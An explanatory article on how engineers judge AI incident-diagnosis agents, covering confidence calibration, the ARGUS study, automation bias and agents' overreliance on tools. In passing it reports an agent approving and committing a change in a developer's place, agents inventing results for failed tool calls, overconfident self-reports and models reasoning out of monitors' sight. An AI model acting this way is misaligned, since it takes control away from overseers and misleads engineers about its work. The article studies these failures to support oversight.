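| Stated confidence | Diagnoses | Right | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 100 | 70 | 70% | 20 points |
| 60% | 60 | 36 | 60% | 0 points |
| 30% | 40 | 16 | 40% | 10 points |

The ECE is 0.5 × 0.20 + 0.3 × 0 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.12. The formula ignores the direction of each gap, so it doesn't show that the agent is overconfident in the first group and underconfident in the last. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) therefore also measures overconfidence, which is average confidence minus accuracy, or 69% − 61% = 8 percentage points in this example.

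A low ECE doesn't make a score useful. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) points out that a constant guess can be perfectly calibrated. The agent in the table is right 61% of the time, so if it marked every diagnosis "61% sure", its ECE would be zero, but an engineer couldn't use those scores to decide which diagnoses to check first.

### Can software estimate its own chances?

In *PACE-LM*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) from Microsoft and the University of Illinois made an early attempt to calibrate root-cause tools. They started from a version of GPT-4 that named the right cause for 43.4% of incidents, and wanted to tell engineers which answers to believe without access to the model's inner workings.

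The method uses a second model as a judge. It retrieves similar past incidents, about 15 on average, from a store of 98,308. The judge first votes yes or no, many times, on whether those incidents provide enough evidence to assess the new one, which produces one score. It then produces a second score by assessing the proposed cause against the same past incidents. A final step uses 2,000 further incidents to calculate how often the proposed cause was right for each combination of the two scores.

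On 3,000 test incidents, the judge's score for the proposed cause alone had an expected calibration error of 0.261. Rescaling the score against past results reduced the error to 0.157, and adding the vote on whether there was enough evidence reduced it to 0.082. The vote helped because it indicated when the judge had few relevant incidents to go on, and in those cases the judge tended to score wrong causes too high and right ones too low.

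An ECE of 0.082 doesn't by itself show that the scores were useful, because giving every answer a score of 43.4% would have produced an ECE close to zero. Better evidence comes from people who reviewed the answers with scores of 80% or more and found 86% of them clearly or very similar to the true cause. Another copy of GPT-4 judged which answers were correct in the main test, and all the incidents came from one company. A team that changed its model or services would have to refit the scores.

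A simpler approach is to ask the agent how sure it is. The Amazon assistant that D'Antonio and Xie tested labels its own confidence High, Medium or Low, and is instructed to leave customer questions to the on-call engineer when its confidence is low. Newer research gives reasons to be wary of such labels. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) compared three ways of prompting agents for their confidence, and in all three the stated confidence was consistently higher than the success rate. One suggested reason is that an agent tends to justify an action it has already committed to instead of criticizing it.

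The scores were still useful for ranking. If an agent gives one diagnosis 95% confidence and another 80%, the first is more likely to be right, even if neither figure is accurate. But *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* found that overconfidence grew as questions became harder. Its questions were not about cloud incidents. If the pattern carries over, self-reported confidence will be least reliable in the hardest incidents, where engineers most need help.

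Software can also show uncertainty by listing more suspects. *Conformal Changepoint Localization and Root Cause Analysis with Corrupted Observations* (2026) describes a method that returns a set of suspects that includes the true origin with a probability the user chooses, such as 90%. If the set contains two services out of 40, the engineer knows where to look, but a set of 25 means the data can't narrow the search much. The method defines the origin as the data stream that changed first, so the guarantee doesn't cover a slow memory leak in the payment service that shows up first in checkout. The guarantee also depends on statistical assumptions that data from a live service may not meet.

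### ARGUS: ten faults and six engineers

Two students and a researcher at Chalmers University of Technology and the University of Gothenburg built ARGUS, an investigation agent, with a company that chose to remain anonymous. In *ARGUS*, Senja, Razavi Zadegan and Leitner (2026) tested the evidence the agent gathered, the quality of its reports and the reactions of working engineers.

The agent, ARGUS, runs on Claude Sonnet 4.6. When an alert appears in the company's Slack chat, ARGUS investigates and posts a report as a reply. It reads the state of the containers, metrics, logs and a messaging system through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting language models to tools. Every connection uses read-only credentials, so ARGUS can't change the system whatever the model writes. Before the investigation starts, software adds background to the prompt from three sources: runbooks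 that share keywords with the alert, similar past incidents, and notes on particular subsystems. If a source has nothing relevant, the prompt contains "none available" in its place, so that the model is less likely to invent something.

ARGUS runs a sufficiency check that rejects any report lacking the minimum evidence for its type of alert, so a plausible explanation alone doesn't end the investigation. The minimum is the container's state and logs for a container that keeps crashing, and the state of the affected storage plus at least one metric or log for a storage alert. The software identifies the missing evidence for the model, and the investigation continues within a fixed budget of queries. The check ensures that certain kinds of evidence are present, but not that they support the conclusion.

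The researchers injected ten faults into a test system, one at a time and once each. ARGUS made 82 tool calls, of which 75 succeeded and seven failed because of missing permissions or credentials. In eight cases, the agent retrieved every kind of evidence that the researchers had listed beforehand as necessary. In the other two, it used other evidence in place of what was missing. For example, when it couldn't read a failed machine's record, it used events and metrics to work out that the machine had stopped reporting.

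Three of the faults set off the same alert, for too few running copies of a service. Their causes were a software version that didn't exist, a health check that always failed, and an invalid command. ARGUS told them apart, so it was relying on more than the name of the alert.

Senja and colleagues report that ARGUS named the correct root cause in all ten cases. Their own scoring was stricter, because full marks for correctness required the exact mechanism:

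| What the raters scored | Fully met | Partially met | Not met |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness: does the report name the exact fault? | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| Evidence: does retrieved data support every claim about the cause? | 7 | 3 | 0 |
| Actionability: could someone carry out the fix as written? | 7 | 1 | 2 |

Two people scored the reports, and an on-call engineer from the company settled their disagreements. The engineer also lowered four scores where both raters had given full marks. One of those reports recommended a command for Amazon's image registry, although the image came from Docker Hub, a different registry. (An image is the packaged copy of a program from which containers start.) The command was specific and looked professional, so a reader had to know where the image came from to see that it was useless.

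### Why engineers trusted the diagnosis and doubted the fix

The researchers then showed some of the reports to six on-call engineers at the company. All six used the diagnosis to form their first hypothesis, and all six questioned the recommended fixes. One said, "If it did not include recommended fixes, I would fully trust it."

Engineers have good reasons to treat a diagnosis and a proposed fix differently. A diagnosis describes the current state of the system, which ARGUS has just examined and an engineer can check. A fix also depends on facts that ARGUS may not have retrieved, such as where an image comes from or what else uses a setting. A wrong diagnosis usually wastes some time, while a wrong command can make the outage worse.

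The six engineers all agreed, but the scores support them less strongly than that suggests. Eight of the ten diagnoses and seven of the ten fixes earned full marks, and the main difference is that two fixes failed completely. One engineer would "fully trust" a report without fixes, but that would be too trusting, because two of the diagnoses missed part of the fault. All six also work for the company that helped build the tool, which may have made them kinder to it, although they criticized it freely.

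The engineers estimated that ARGUS saved them 20 to 30 minutes on unfamiliar faults in the messaging system and two to five minutes on routine ones. The estimated savings were largest on the faults they knew least about, where they would also have had the most trouble spotting a mistake. One of the six, who had been at the company for only three months, found that a report on the messaging system explained enough to suggest the next step, but had little basis for noticing if the explanation was wrong.

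The engineers wanted to see a run of correct reports before letting ARGUS run a short list of approved commands. Later, they might also let it make changes that can only restrict access. Nobody proposed letting it act entirely alone. Senja and colleagues conclude that proposing commands should be a separate function that a company has to switch on.

### A confidence label that measures retrieval

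Each ARGUS report carries a confidence label. In a prototype, the model chose its own score, but the score varied between runs of the same case. The researchers replaced it with a fixed rule based on the share of tool calls that succeeded and how many of the three background sources contributed something. If every call succeeded and at least two sources contributed, the label is "Very High". If at least 60% of calls succeeded and at least one source contributed, it is "High". Lower values lead to "Medium", "Low" or "Very Low".

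Applying the rule to the published counts gives the labels below. The last three columns are the raters' final scores.

| Fault | Successful calls | Label | Correctness | Evidence | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High error rate | 20 of 20 | Very High | Partial | Partial | Not met |
| Too few copies, nonexistent version | 2 of 2 | Very High | Full | Full | Not met |
| Automatic scaling at its limit | 4 of 4 | Very High | Full | Full | Full |
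| Failed scheduled job | 10 of 10 | Very High | Full | Full | Full |
| Machine not responding | 7 of 11 | High | Full | Partial | Full |
| Storage filling up | 7 of 8 | High | Full | Full | Full |
| Container crashing repeatedly | 6 of 6 | Very High | Partial | Full | Partial |
| Too few copies, faulty health check | 3 of 3 | Very High | Full | Full | Full |
| Message stores out of step | 11 of 13 | High | Full | Partial | Full |
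| Too few copies, invalid command | 5 of 5 | Very High | Full | Full | Full |

In the first case, a high error rate, all 20 calls succeeded and all three background sources contributed, so the label is "Very High". Yet its report scored worst of the ten. The diagnosis was only partly right, and the fix listed general connection checks that would not have addressed the problems identified in the report. The fix also included checking the connection to Vault, a store for passwords and keys that appeared nowhere in the evidence.

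All three diagnoses labelled "High" were fully correct, compared with five of the seven labelled "Very High". Ten cases are far too few to show that diagnoses with the higher label are less likely to be correct, but they give no sign that the label predicts a correct diagnosis. It predicts the evidence score somewhat better, since that score was full in six of the seven "Very High" cases and one of the three "High" ones.

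The rule's inputs explain this. A call succeeds if it returns data, even if the data is unrelated to the fault. A runbook counts if its keywords match the alert, even if its advice doesn't apply. Two successful calls produce the same label as 20. The storage case missed "Very High" because of one failed lookup that no longer mattered, since ARGUS had already found the cause. The fixed rule improves on the prototype by always giving the same label for the same inputs, but this consistency doesn't make the label accurate.

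Other computed scores have the same limitation. *Evidence-Grounded Ensemble Diagnosis of 802.11 Packet Captures* (2026) describes a system that diagnoses Wi-Fi faults from recorded traffic and accepts its own answer if a computed score reaches 0.70. The score doesn't reliably predict whether the answer is right, partly because 96% of the answers are right. It does identify recordings with ambiguous evidence, which is useful if engineers understand that 0.70 doesn't mean a 70% chance of being right.

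Two of the engineers found the ARGUS label useful as a sign of how complete the evidence was. Three ignored it under stress or considered it harmful, and one of them warned that a high label early in an incident could send the whole team in the wrong direction. Senja and colleagues think the engineers who dismissed the label wanted to know whether the diagnosis was correct, whereas the label describes the quality of the evidence.

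Several engineers proposed that gaps in the evidence could lower the confidence label, but that nothing should raise it above what the evidence supports. This is sensible, because a missing log is a stronger reason for doubt than a successful query is for belief. But it wouldn't have helped in the high error rate case, where no call failed and the evidence had no listed gaps. It would be simpler to drop the word "confidence" and print "20 of 20 queries succeeded".

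### What the agent can't see

One of the engineers described a real incident in which a scheduled job had failed. ARGUS correctly reported that the system couldn't download the job's image, but not that an automatic cleanup policy in Amazon's image registry had deleted it. ARGUS had no connection to the company's Amazon account, so it couldn't see the policy or the deletion.

The report's findings were correct, but it didn't indicate that the investigation had stopped where the agent's access ended. Beyond that point was a coverage gap, a part of the system that the agent can't see because it lacks access or instrumentation. Someone who assumed the report was complete might have restarted the job several times. Another engineer described reading that an image was missing and going straight to Amazon's console, which worked because that engineer knew where the image should have been.

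A failed query is easier to notice than a query that the agent had no way to make. ARGUS lists its failed calls in a collapsed block at the end of each report. It had no Amazon connection, so it made no Amazon calls and had no Amazon failures to list. The confidence rule also doesn't account for queries the agent couldn't make, so a report with a gap this large can still earn "Very High". A company could reduce the problem by comparing the agent's connections with a list of everything its services depend on, and printing the missing ones at the top of each report: "This agent cannot access the Amazon account or the domain name provider."

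Senja and colleagues argue that the main weakness of ARGUS is limited access, not the model, because no call failed through bad reasoning. The deleted image supports this argument. Their table supports it less, since every call succeeded in the three cases with weak fixes. Wider access would help when evidence is missing, but not when ARGUS misuses the evidence it has.

A query can succeed even when data is missing. If a search for payment errors returns nothing, either there were no errors or the logs never arrived. Searching for *any* payment log line from the same ten minutes usually shows which. Zhao and colleagues want agents to keep a ledger that records, for each request, the hypothesis it tests, the period it covers and whether the returned data was complete. A reader could then tell whether an empty result means that nothing happened or that telemetry is missing.

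### Comparing the aids to judgment

Engineers already have ways of judging one another's claims. John Allspaw says in Salter's Q&A that how much he questions a colleague's assertion depends on his past experience with the person, what they said earlier in the incident, and how they explain reaching their conclusion. Beth Adele Long adds that checking an AI system's "wall of text" takes much more effort than sizing up a colleague's short statement. Four things can make a machine's diagnosis easier to judge:

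| Aid | What it helps the engineer judge | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| A query the engineer can rerun | Whether the observation is real | Contrary evidence that the agent never looked for |
| Provenance | Whether the observation concerns the right service, version and time | Data that was wrong or incomplete at the source |
| Stated unknowns | How far the evidence reaches | Gaps that nobody listed |
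| A track record by type of incident | How often similar diagnoses were right | Whether this one is an exception |

**Rerunning a query** is the quickest way to check the evidence it returned. Garcia-Hernandez and colleagues report that being able to make such checks helped win over Log-Insight's users. The query needs fixed start and end times, because "the last 15 minutes" will return different data half an hour later.

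An engineer doesn't have time to rerun every query, and most of the evidence in a report would look the same under rival hypotheses. In the payment incident, the comparison between the old and new versions did the most to identify the release, so the engineer should repeat that query first and then run one that the agent didn't. Zhao and colleagues warn that experts may accept a recommendation because its records look familiar, even when the agent's collection method left out contrary evidence.

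**Provenance** is the record of which query, source and time window a piece of evidence came from. "Payment memory is at 92%" is much easier to judge if the engineer knows that the reading covers the new version of the payment service from 14:02 to 14:10, and that memory was at 55% at the same time yesterday. The time window also lets the engineer notice that somebody restarted the servers at 14:11, after the reading. Zhao and colleagues would also record the software version that produced the evidence, since log formats change between releases and a new format can look like new behavior. The source matters for security because log text may come from outsiders, so agents and engineers should treat it as data and never as instructions.

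An agent's **stated unknowns** are most useful when it is allowed to finish without an answer. *JustDiag!* (Bi, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that breaks each hypothesis into claims and marks the evidence on each claim as supporting, contradicting or insufficient. If the agent ends an investigation as "stalled", it still reports its best hypothesis, the remaining alternatives and the check that would distinguish between them.

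In one case, a flood of connections coincided with heavy load and storage problems. A version of the agent without this record declared the case resolved and identified the disks as the cause. The full version considered an overloaded application more likely, but didn't rule out storage and recommended a further check. An engineer given the first report would probably have started work on the disks.

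Across 66 real incidents from a large data center, the record raised the average score for the final diagnosis, as judged by a language model, from 51.0 to 57.7 out of 100. It also increased the time per case from 316 to 457 seconds. Only three cases ended as stalled, which is too few to show that the agent stops at the right times.

In a ten-case test, Bi and colleagues also removed the links between findings and evidence. The score for the investigation's record fell from 53.8 to 35.4, but the score for the final diagnosis fell only from 53.6 to 49.1. The agent could still write a plausible diagnosis without the links, so how well a report reads is a poor guide to how much evidence supports it.

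Of the four aids, only **track records** measure how often the agent is right, and they take a long time to build. If an agent has been right in 21 of 30 incidents, its true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 54% to 86%. Splitting those 30 incidents into four types leaves seven or eight of each, which is hardly enough to distinguish a good agent from one that is right half the time. A new model or a change to the agent's tools also makes the old record less relevant.

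The record should include cases where the agent gave no answer. Otherwise, as Zhao and colleagues point out, an agent can look more accurate by attempting only the easy cases. Agreement between several models, which the Kiro team uses for ambiguous judgments, can't replace a record of results.

### Why a query is better evidence than an explanation

Agents can usually explain how they reached a conclusion, but the explanation may not match how they actually reached it. Bi and colleagues cite earlier research that found a model's written reasoning can be incomplete, made up after the fact, or only loosely connected to what produced the answer.

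This may be getting worse. The UK government's AI Security Institute, which tests new models before release, reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues add in the paper behind that post, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), that some are weakening faster than they expected.

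*What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang, Low and colleagues, 2026), a study from OpenAI, similarly reports that models with better initial training can do more reasoning without writing it down, and that some later training can give models more control over what their written reasoning contains. Both studies are about overseeing AI agents in general, not diagnosing outages, but an engineer who reads an agent's account of its investigation faces the same difficulty.

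Suppose an agent writes, "I checked the database and ruled it out." The model generates that sentence, but the software around the model records each query as it happens. An engineer can use this record to see whether the agent queried the database, and for which period, then run the query again. The result doesn't depend on why the model chose that query. If the record contains no such query, the database has not been ruled out.

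## What goes wrong during an incident when people rely on the machine too much?

Rerunning one of an agent's queries takes a minute or two, and an engineer can easily skip it during an outage. If the agent is wrong, automation bias can then lead to an error of commission, such as restarting a healthy database because the agent identified it as the cause, or an error of omission, such as missing a full disk because the agent didn't report it. *Trusting the Tool* (Liu and Gao, 2026) takes both terms from earlier research on automation.

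Complacency is a separate failure from automation bias. Complacent people have stopped monitoring the process that the automation supports, so they don't notice when it fails, according to slides on the website of the National Academies, which advise the US government on science. An engineer who no longer opens the dashboards on quiet nights is complacent. In automation bias, people do what the automation recommends without looking at the data behind it. For example, an engineer might read "database overloaded" in a report and restart the database without checking it first. Clearer reports might reduce automation bias, but they won't help an engineer who has stopped reading them.

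An engineer can be right to follow advice that turns out to be wrong. If an agent has been right in 90% of similar incidents, its main query checks out, and the repair is easy to undo, the engineer should act on its diagnosis, even though it will be wrong one time in ten. But an engineer who restarts a database without checking the agent's diagnosis has relied on it too much, even if the restart works. Reviewers therefore have to ask what the engineer could have checked at the time and how long it would have taken.

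### How a wrong diagnosis survives

Such errors can build on one another. Suppose that in the payment incident, the latest release is filling its memory, so each payment takes longer and keeps its database connection open longer. At 14:10 the agent reports that the payment database is overloaded, citing a rise in open connections from 200 to 900. The figures are correct, but the agent has mistaken an effect of the memory problem for the cause of the incident.

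The engineer opens the database dashboard and sees 900 connections. This seems to confirm the agent's diagnosis, although a stalled payment service would produce the same number. Endsley (2023) argues in *Ironies of artificial intelligence* that people anchor on an AI system's recommendation and then gather information around it, which leads to confirmation bias.

Siddique (2026), in *The Competence Shadow*, suggests another reason why an early diagnosis narrows the search. Checking what the machine found offers visible progress and a clear end, while looking for what it missed offers neither. Siddique estimates that engineers reviewing an AI system's analysis spend 60% to 70% of their effort checking it, which would leave six to eight minutes of a 20-minute investigation for everything else. The estimate is an unmeasured assumption from a theory about safety analysis for machines such as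 robots. Siddique also expects people to doubt and drop their own findings when they aren't in the machine's analysis, so an engineer who notices the memory graph may not bring it up.

The agent's report also includes the sentence "Payment service memory is normal," but the memory query timed out and the agent made up the result. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) tested for this problem with eight tools, nine types of tool fault and 30 tasks. Some agents that couldn't get a result stated a specific one anyway. Models differ in this respect. In one case from *AgentAbstain* (2026), the researchers removed a tool that the agent had to use before requesting disaster supplies. One model made up its results without calling any tool. GPT-5.5 reported that the tool was unavailable, and Claude Opus 4.7 named the missing tool and gave the user three options.

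Meanwhile, the memory detector has raised no alerts, and the engineer takes this as a sign of health. How strong a sign it is depends on what the detector covers. If the detector catches 90% of memory faults and rarely raises false alarms, the absence of an alert cuts the odds of a memory fault to about a tenth of what they were. If it skips the new version because it has no baseline for it, it raises no alert whether or not there is a fault, so the odds don't change. The dashboard may show the same green icon in both cases.

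Agents make this mistake too. In another *AgentAbstain* case, Gemini 3 Flash called a tool to check some evidence and then declared the timestamps "verified", although the tool doesn't assess whether a person could have been in those places at those times. Automation can also stop a detector from firing by compensating for a fault. In Reed's example, an autopilot corrects for a faulty rudder until it reaches its limit and switches off, and the plane suddenly veers. Automatic scaling can similarly hide a slow service by adding servers.

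At 14:25 the agent asks to raise the database's connection limit. The engineer has approved 60 of its proposals without any trouble, so they approve this one in five seconds, and more stalled payments pile up on the database. The 60 harmless proposals are weaker evidence than they seem, because if one proposal in 50 were harmful, there would still be a 30% chance (0.98⁶⁰) of seeing none in 60. At that rate, an engineer who approved everything unread would be right 98% of the time and would have little sign that the review had stopped working. By then the review would catch almost no harmful proposals, so there would be little reason to wait for approval.

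### The experiment with nurses

In Salter's August 2026 Q&A, Beth Adele Long says that bad AI predictions harm performance much more than good ones improve it. She credits the point to a talk by Reed. In his QCon talk, Reed took it from an experiment with nurses, which is very probably the source of her remark. Morey, Rayo and Woods describe the experiment in *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (2025), a month after publishing it in *npj Digital Medicine*.

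In the experiment, 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses each reviewed ten past cases from intensive care. They saw each patient's vital signs and laboratory results, and rated their concern on a scale that Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025) gives as 0 to 10. Good performance meant high concern for patients who were heading for an emergency and low concern for the others. The participants worked under four conditions:

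- without AI
- with a percentage predicting how likely the patient was to need emergency care
- with notes that highlighted relevant data
- with both the prediction and the notes.

Participants did 53% to 67% better with AI than without it when its predictions were most accurate, but 96% to 120% worse when they were most misleading. Adding notes to the predictions made no significant difference, even though the university says the notes didn't support the inaccurate ones. The tool displayed its prediction as a solid red bar, which Rayo says overwhelmed everything else.

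The misleading predictions worsened performance most strikingly on cases participants handled easily by themselves. Participants did not reliably recognize when a prediction was wrong, and seeing it seems to have changed how they interpreted the patient's data. Morey and colleagues don't attribute the effect to laziness or to a conscious decision to let the machine decide.

The figures compare the best predictions with the worst, so they don't show that such a tool does more harm than good overall. At the midpoints, a good prediction adds about 60% and a bad one subtracts about 108%. If every prediction were one or the other, the tool would help on average as long as fewer than about 36% were bad (60 ÷ 168).

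Some of this may not apply to cloud operations. Most participants were undergraduates, and the tool gave them a percentage instead of a diagnosis with queries they could rerun. They rated each patient from a prepared display, while an engineer can query the system, ask a colleague, or undo a release and see what happens. The experiment also deliberately included both good and bad predictions, so it can't show how often a tool misleads people in ordinary use.

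Notes without a prediction had smaller effects in both directions. Reed concludes that AI works better when it gathers data and directs attention than when it recommends an answer. Using AI this way would reduce the harm from a bad diagnosis but also give up some of the benefit of a good one.

Studies of other professionals have found similar effects. *Theoretical Exploration of Error Thresholds for Clinical AI Decision Support in Nursing* (Tajima, 2026) cites an experiment in which 223 physicians and nurses assessed wounds. Correct AI advice raised the odds of a correct decision about tenfold, and incorrect advice significantly reduced accuracy. More experienced clinicians were better at resisting wrong advice, but Morey and colleagues say that experience doesn't reliably predict who will recover from a machine's mistakes.

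In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts judged whether the share of tumor cells in a sample was above 25%, and then saw an AI estimate. In 560 assessments, they switched their answer to match the AI's 67 times, correcting 29 errors and abandoning 38 correct judgments. Those 38 cases are about 7% of all assessments, but the AI was right in many of the 560, so the experts followed wrong advice more than 7% of the time they received it. Time pressure didn't make these reversals more frequent, but it appeared to make the resulting errors larger. That is a worrying sign for outages, which are nearly always urgent.

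### A thousand incidents

A machine can help a team solve more incidents overall and still make it much worse at the ones the machine gets wrong. Suppose a company has 1,000 incidents, and the machine finds the right cause in 850. Engineers working alone would solve 700, including 90 of the 150 that the machine gets wrong. With the machine's help, they would solve 870, but only 30 of those 150.

| Who investigates | Machine right (850) | Machine wrong (150) | Total solved |
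|---|---|---|---|
| Machine alone | 850 | 0 | 850 |
| Engineers alone | 610 | 90 | 700 |
| Engineers with the machine | 840 | 30 | 870 |
| Best use of both | 850 | 90 | 940 |

The engineers' overall success rate rises from 70% to 87%, but on the incidents that the machine gets wrong, it falls from 60% to 20%. A company that tracks only the overall rate would miss this drop. Endsley cites the psychologist Christopher Wickens's term for this pattern, the "lumberjack effect", in which automation improves routine performance but can make failures in unusual situations more catastrophic.

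The company gains 230 solved incidents and loses 60, so it is worse off if a lost incident costs, on average, more than about 3.8 times as much as a gained one. This is quite possible, since agents do worst on unfamiliar faults, which may also cause the longest outages.

The engineers in the example aren't following the machine blindly. Tajima gives a formula for the error rate of a person and a machine together:

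error = R × (1 − A) + (1 − R) × (1 − p),

where R is the share of cases in which the person follows the machine, A is the machine's accuracy and p is the person's own accuracy. With A at 0.85 and p at 0.70, the lowest possible error rate is 15%, which requires always following the machine. The engineers' error rate is only 13%. They beat the formula because it assumes that people follow right and wrong advice equally often, and they don't.

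If the engineers either adopt the machine's answer or rely entirely on their own, the table implies that they follow about 96% of its right answers and 67% of its wrong ones. Following only 33% of the wrong answers would save 30 more incidents. But general suspicion would also make them reject more right answers. If they followed only 90% of the right answers, they would lose 14 incidents, leaving a net gain of 16.

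### Three stories from Reed's talk

Reed also told three stories about AI during or just before incidents. He collected them from other engineers and gave no company names, so they show what can happen but not how often.

In one case, a developer asked Claude to add a translation for a piece of text and to check with the developer before changing the wording. Claude gave the job to a second agent, then approved the work in the developer's place and told the agent to commit the change, which caused an incident. Reed observes that a person told not to touch a button generally wouldn't tell someone else that it's fine to press it. The developer had asked for approval in a prompt, and an agent can misapply instructions in a prompt. A permission system that blocked the change until a person signed off would have been harder to get around.

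One company was running two versions of a service, one written in the programming language Java and the other in Go, and the Go version left some data untagged. During an incident, the responders asked an AI tool to copy the missing feature from Java to Go. The new code caused a second incident, though Reed would have expected such a small, well-defined task to suit AI perfectly. The code had no automated tests because nobody had asked for any. The responders also struggled to review it because they didn't know Go, which was why they were using AI, and the person who had written the service had left long ago.

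The Go incident lasted several days. Reed thinks the AI-written code made it last two or three times longer, though he admits he can't prove that. A late-2026 model would probably write better Go, but the responders would still have had trouble reviewing it. Reed believes the incident commander would probably have found someone who knew Go if the team had said it was using AI. He therefore mainly asks engineers to tell the person coordinating an incident when they use AI and what they're using it for.

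In the last story, someone in an incident chat asked for confirmation that two colleagues were away and would be back by 7:40. An AI tool connected to the company's chat system replied, uninvited, that it had searched the company's knowledge. It suggested that both colleagues were away and should be back soon. Nobody relied on it, but it interrupted people who were trying to concentrate.

### Why a better agent can be harder to judge

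Endsley argues that AI becomes harder to supervise as it becomes more capable and fluent. Parts of her 2023 paper are out of date, such as the claim that ChatGPT can only rephrase what is in its data. Her argument about supervision doesn't depend on that claim, and it may matter more as agents improve.

Engineers get less practice at spotting an agent's errors when those errors are rare. An engineer who handles four incidents a month sees about two mistakes a month if the agent is wrong half the time, and soon learns what they look like. If the agent is wrong 2% of the time, the engineer sees about one mistake a year, and it may well involve a part of the system that has changed since the last one. The agent changes too, so what the engineer learned about an old version may not apply to the new one.

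People can compensate for an unreliable system by paying more attention when they expect trouble, but only if they know when they have lost track of the situation. Endsley cites a review of 37 studies that found very little correlation between how well people thought they understood a situation and how well they did. In a survey of Tesla drivers, 46% believed Autopilot improved their awareness of their surroundings, while 45% reported becoming more complacent.

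Fluent language makes the problem worse by hiding the cues people normally use to decide how much to believe, such as the source of the information, its age and whether any of it conflicts. In the payment incident, a graph of memory use would have shown the ten-minute gap in the data, but the sentence "Payment service memory is normal" reads the same whether the agent had ten minutes of data or none. Endsley wants AI systems to display their sources and how reliable their information is, but warns that people making decisions in real time can't study long explanations.

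An engineer's impression that a report helped is also weak evidence that it did. In *Beyond the Traceback* (2026), programmers rated AI-written error messages as clearer and more helpful than standard ones, but they didn't reliably fix more errors or fix them faster. In Salter's Q&A, Allspaw cites a METR study in which developers using early-2025 AI tools believed the tools had made them 20% faster, when they had taken 19% longer. Newer tools may well save time, but people could still misjudge how much.

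### Agents trust their own tools too

An investigation agent can also rely too much on its detectors, its search tools and any other agents it uses. Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, gave 14 models a web search, a second language model that summarized documents, and a program that ran code. They then altered what the tools returned. The "override rate" below counts only the questions that a model could answer correctly without the tool.

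| Tool with plausible but false results | How often the agent passed them on | Override rate |
|---|---|---|
| Web search | 68.0% | 56.4% |
| Summaries by another model | 40.1% | 26.8% |
| Code execution | 35.5% | 33.5% |

All 14 models knew that Laika was the first animal to orbit the Earth, but several changed their answer to Albert II after seeing altered search results. Stronger models did this too. In a smaller test of web search, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6 gave up a correct answer 33% to 40% of the time. Some agents questioned the false result in their reasoning or wrote down the correct answer, but they rarely warned the user, so an engineer who read only the final report would usually not learn of the conflict.

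Better models may not solve this. Yang and colleagues found that larger models usually resisted false results better, though not with every tool. *When the Tool Decides* (2026) reports the opposite for agents that used a graph neural network, a model trained on linked data. Agents with stronger language models adopted the tool's output more completely. In *Don't Blindly Trust It* (2026), agents that kept receiving misleading results could do worse than agents that received none, much like the nurses.

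Liu and Gao tested whether the effect of false information depends on what it claims. They asked models to look for security flaws in 916 pairs of program functions, each with a flawed and a repaired version, and gave them notes from an analysis program. Some notes were false alarms, which claimed that a safety check was missing when it was there, and others were false assurances, which claimed that a missing check was present. False alarms did not significantly reduce accuracy in any of the 11 model configurations, but false assurances reduced the share of real flaws that models found by up to 19 percentage points.

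One model, deepseek-chat, disputed false alarms in 80% of its answers but false assurances in only 28%. When the researchers asked it to check each claim separately, it refuted 79% of the false alarms and 76% of the false assurances. The model could therefore refute most false assurances, but usually didn't unless asked to check them. Liu and Gao suggest that an alarm prompts the model to look for the missing check, while an assurance leads it to stop looking.

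The study covered program code rather than outages, but a monitoring tool's "database healthy" status is also an assurance. If that status is wrong, an agent may rule out the database and never mention it in the report, which leaves the engineer with no claim to check.

### What helps, and what it costs in minutes

Engineers could use four remedies during an incident or while preparing for one. The times below are rough estimates because the experiments didn't take place during outages.

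| Remedy | Added delay | Extra staff time | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write down a hypothesis before seeing the agent's | None while the agent is working, otherwise 2 minutes | 2 minutes | Mixed, from experiments with people |
| Name a rival explanation and test it | 4 minutes | 4 minutes | Some, from experiments with people |
| Have someone else investigate independently | None if they work in parallel, 15 minutes if everyone waits | 15 minutes | Mostly theory, plus tests on language models |
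| Practice on diagnoses with planted errors | None | 30 minutes a month | None yet as a remedy |

**Forming a hypothesis first** keeps the agent's answer from becoming the engineer's starting point. Researchers call such steps cognitive forcing functions because they make people think instead of automatically accepting an answer. *AI Watchdog* (2026) summarizes earlier experiments in which these steps reduced automation bias more reliably than explanations did. But three versions failed in a study of 373 people who assessed the risk of violence by psychiatric patients. The pathology experts also made their own judgments first and still abandoned 38 correct ones.

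An engineer who is awake can write a hypothesis while the agent is still working, but one who wakes up to a finished report has to delay reading it to write one first. The software could show the alert and the main graphs for two minutes before revealing the conclusion.

**Requiring a rival explanation** makes the engineer ask how the diagnosis could be wrong. According to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), earlier research found that this significantly reduced over-reliance compared with ordinary AI explanations. People often found the most effective versions frustrating, so engineers under pressure might enter anything to get past the question. The rival explanation also has to predict something different from the diagnosis, so that a query can test it.

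In the 1,000-incident example, suppose this step halves how often engineers follow wrong diagnoses and doesn't change how often they follow right ones. It would prevent engineers from following a wrong diagnosis in 30 incidents and add 4,000 minutes of delay across all 1,000, or 133 minutes for each error prevented. It would therefore reduce total outage time only if following a wrong diagnosis typically prolongs an outage by more than two hours. If the company used the step only on the 100 riskiest incidents, and these included 40 of the machine's mistakes, it would prevent eight errors and add 50 minutes of delay for each.

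**An independent investigator** should start from the alert and the telemetry, without seeing the agent's diagnosis. Siddique's theory supports this because the agent's answer can't narrow the search of someone who hasn't seen it. In the example, the investigator, the agent or both would find the right cause in 940 incidents. When their answers conflict, somebody still has to choose between them and may wrongly choose the agent's.

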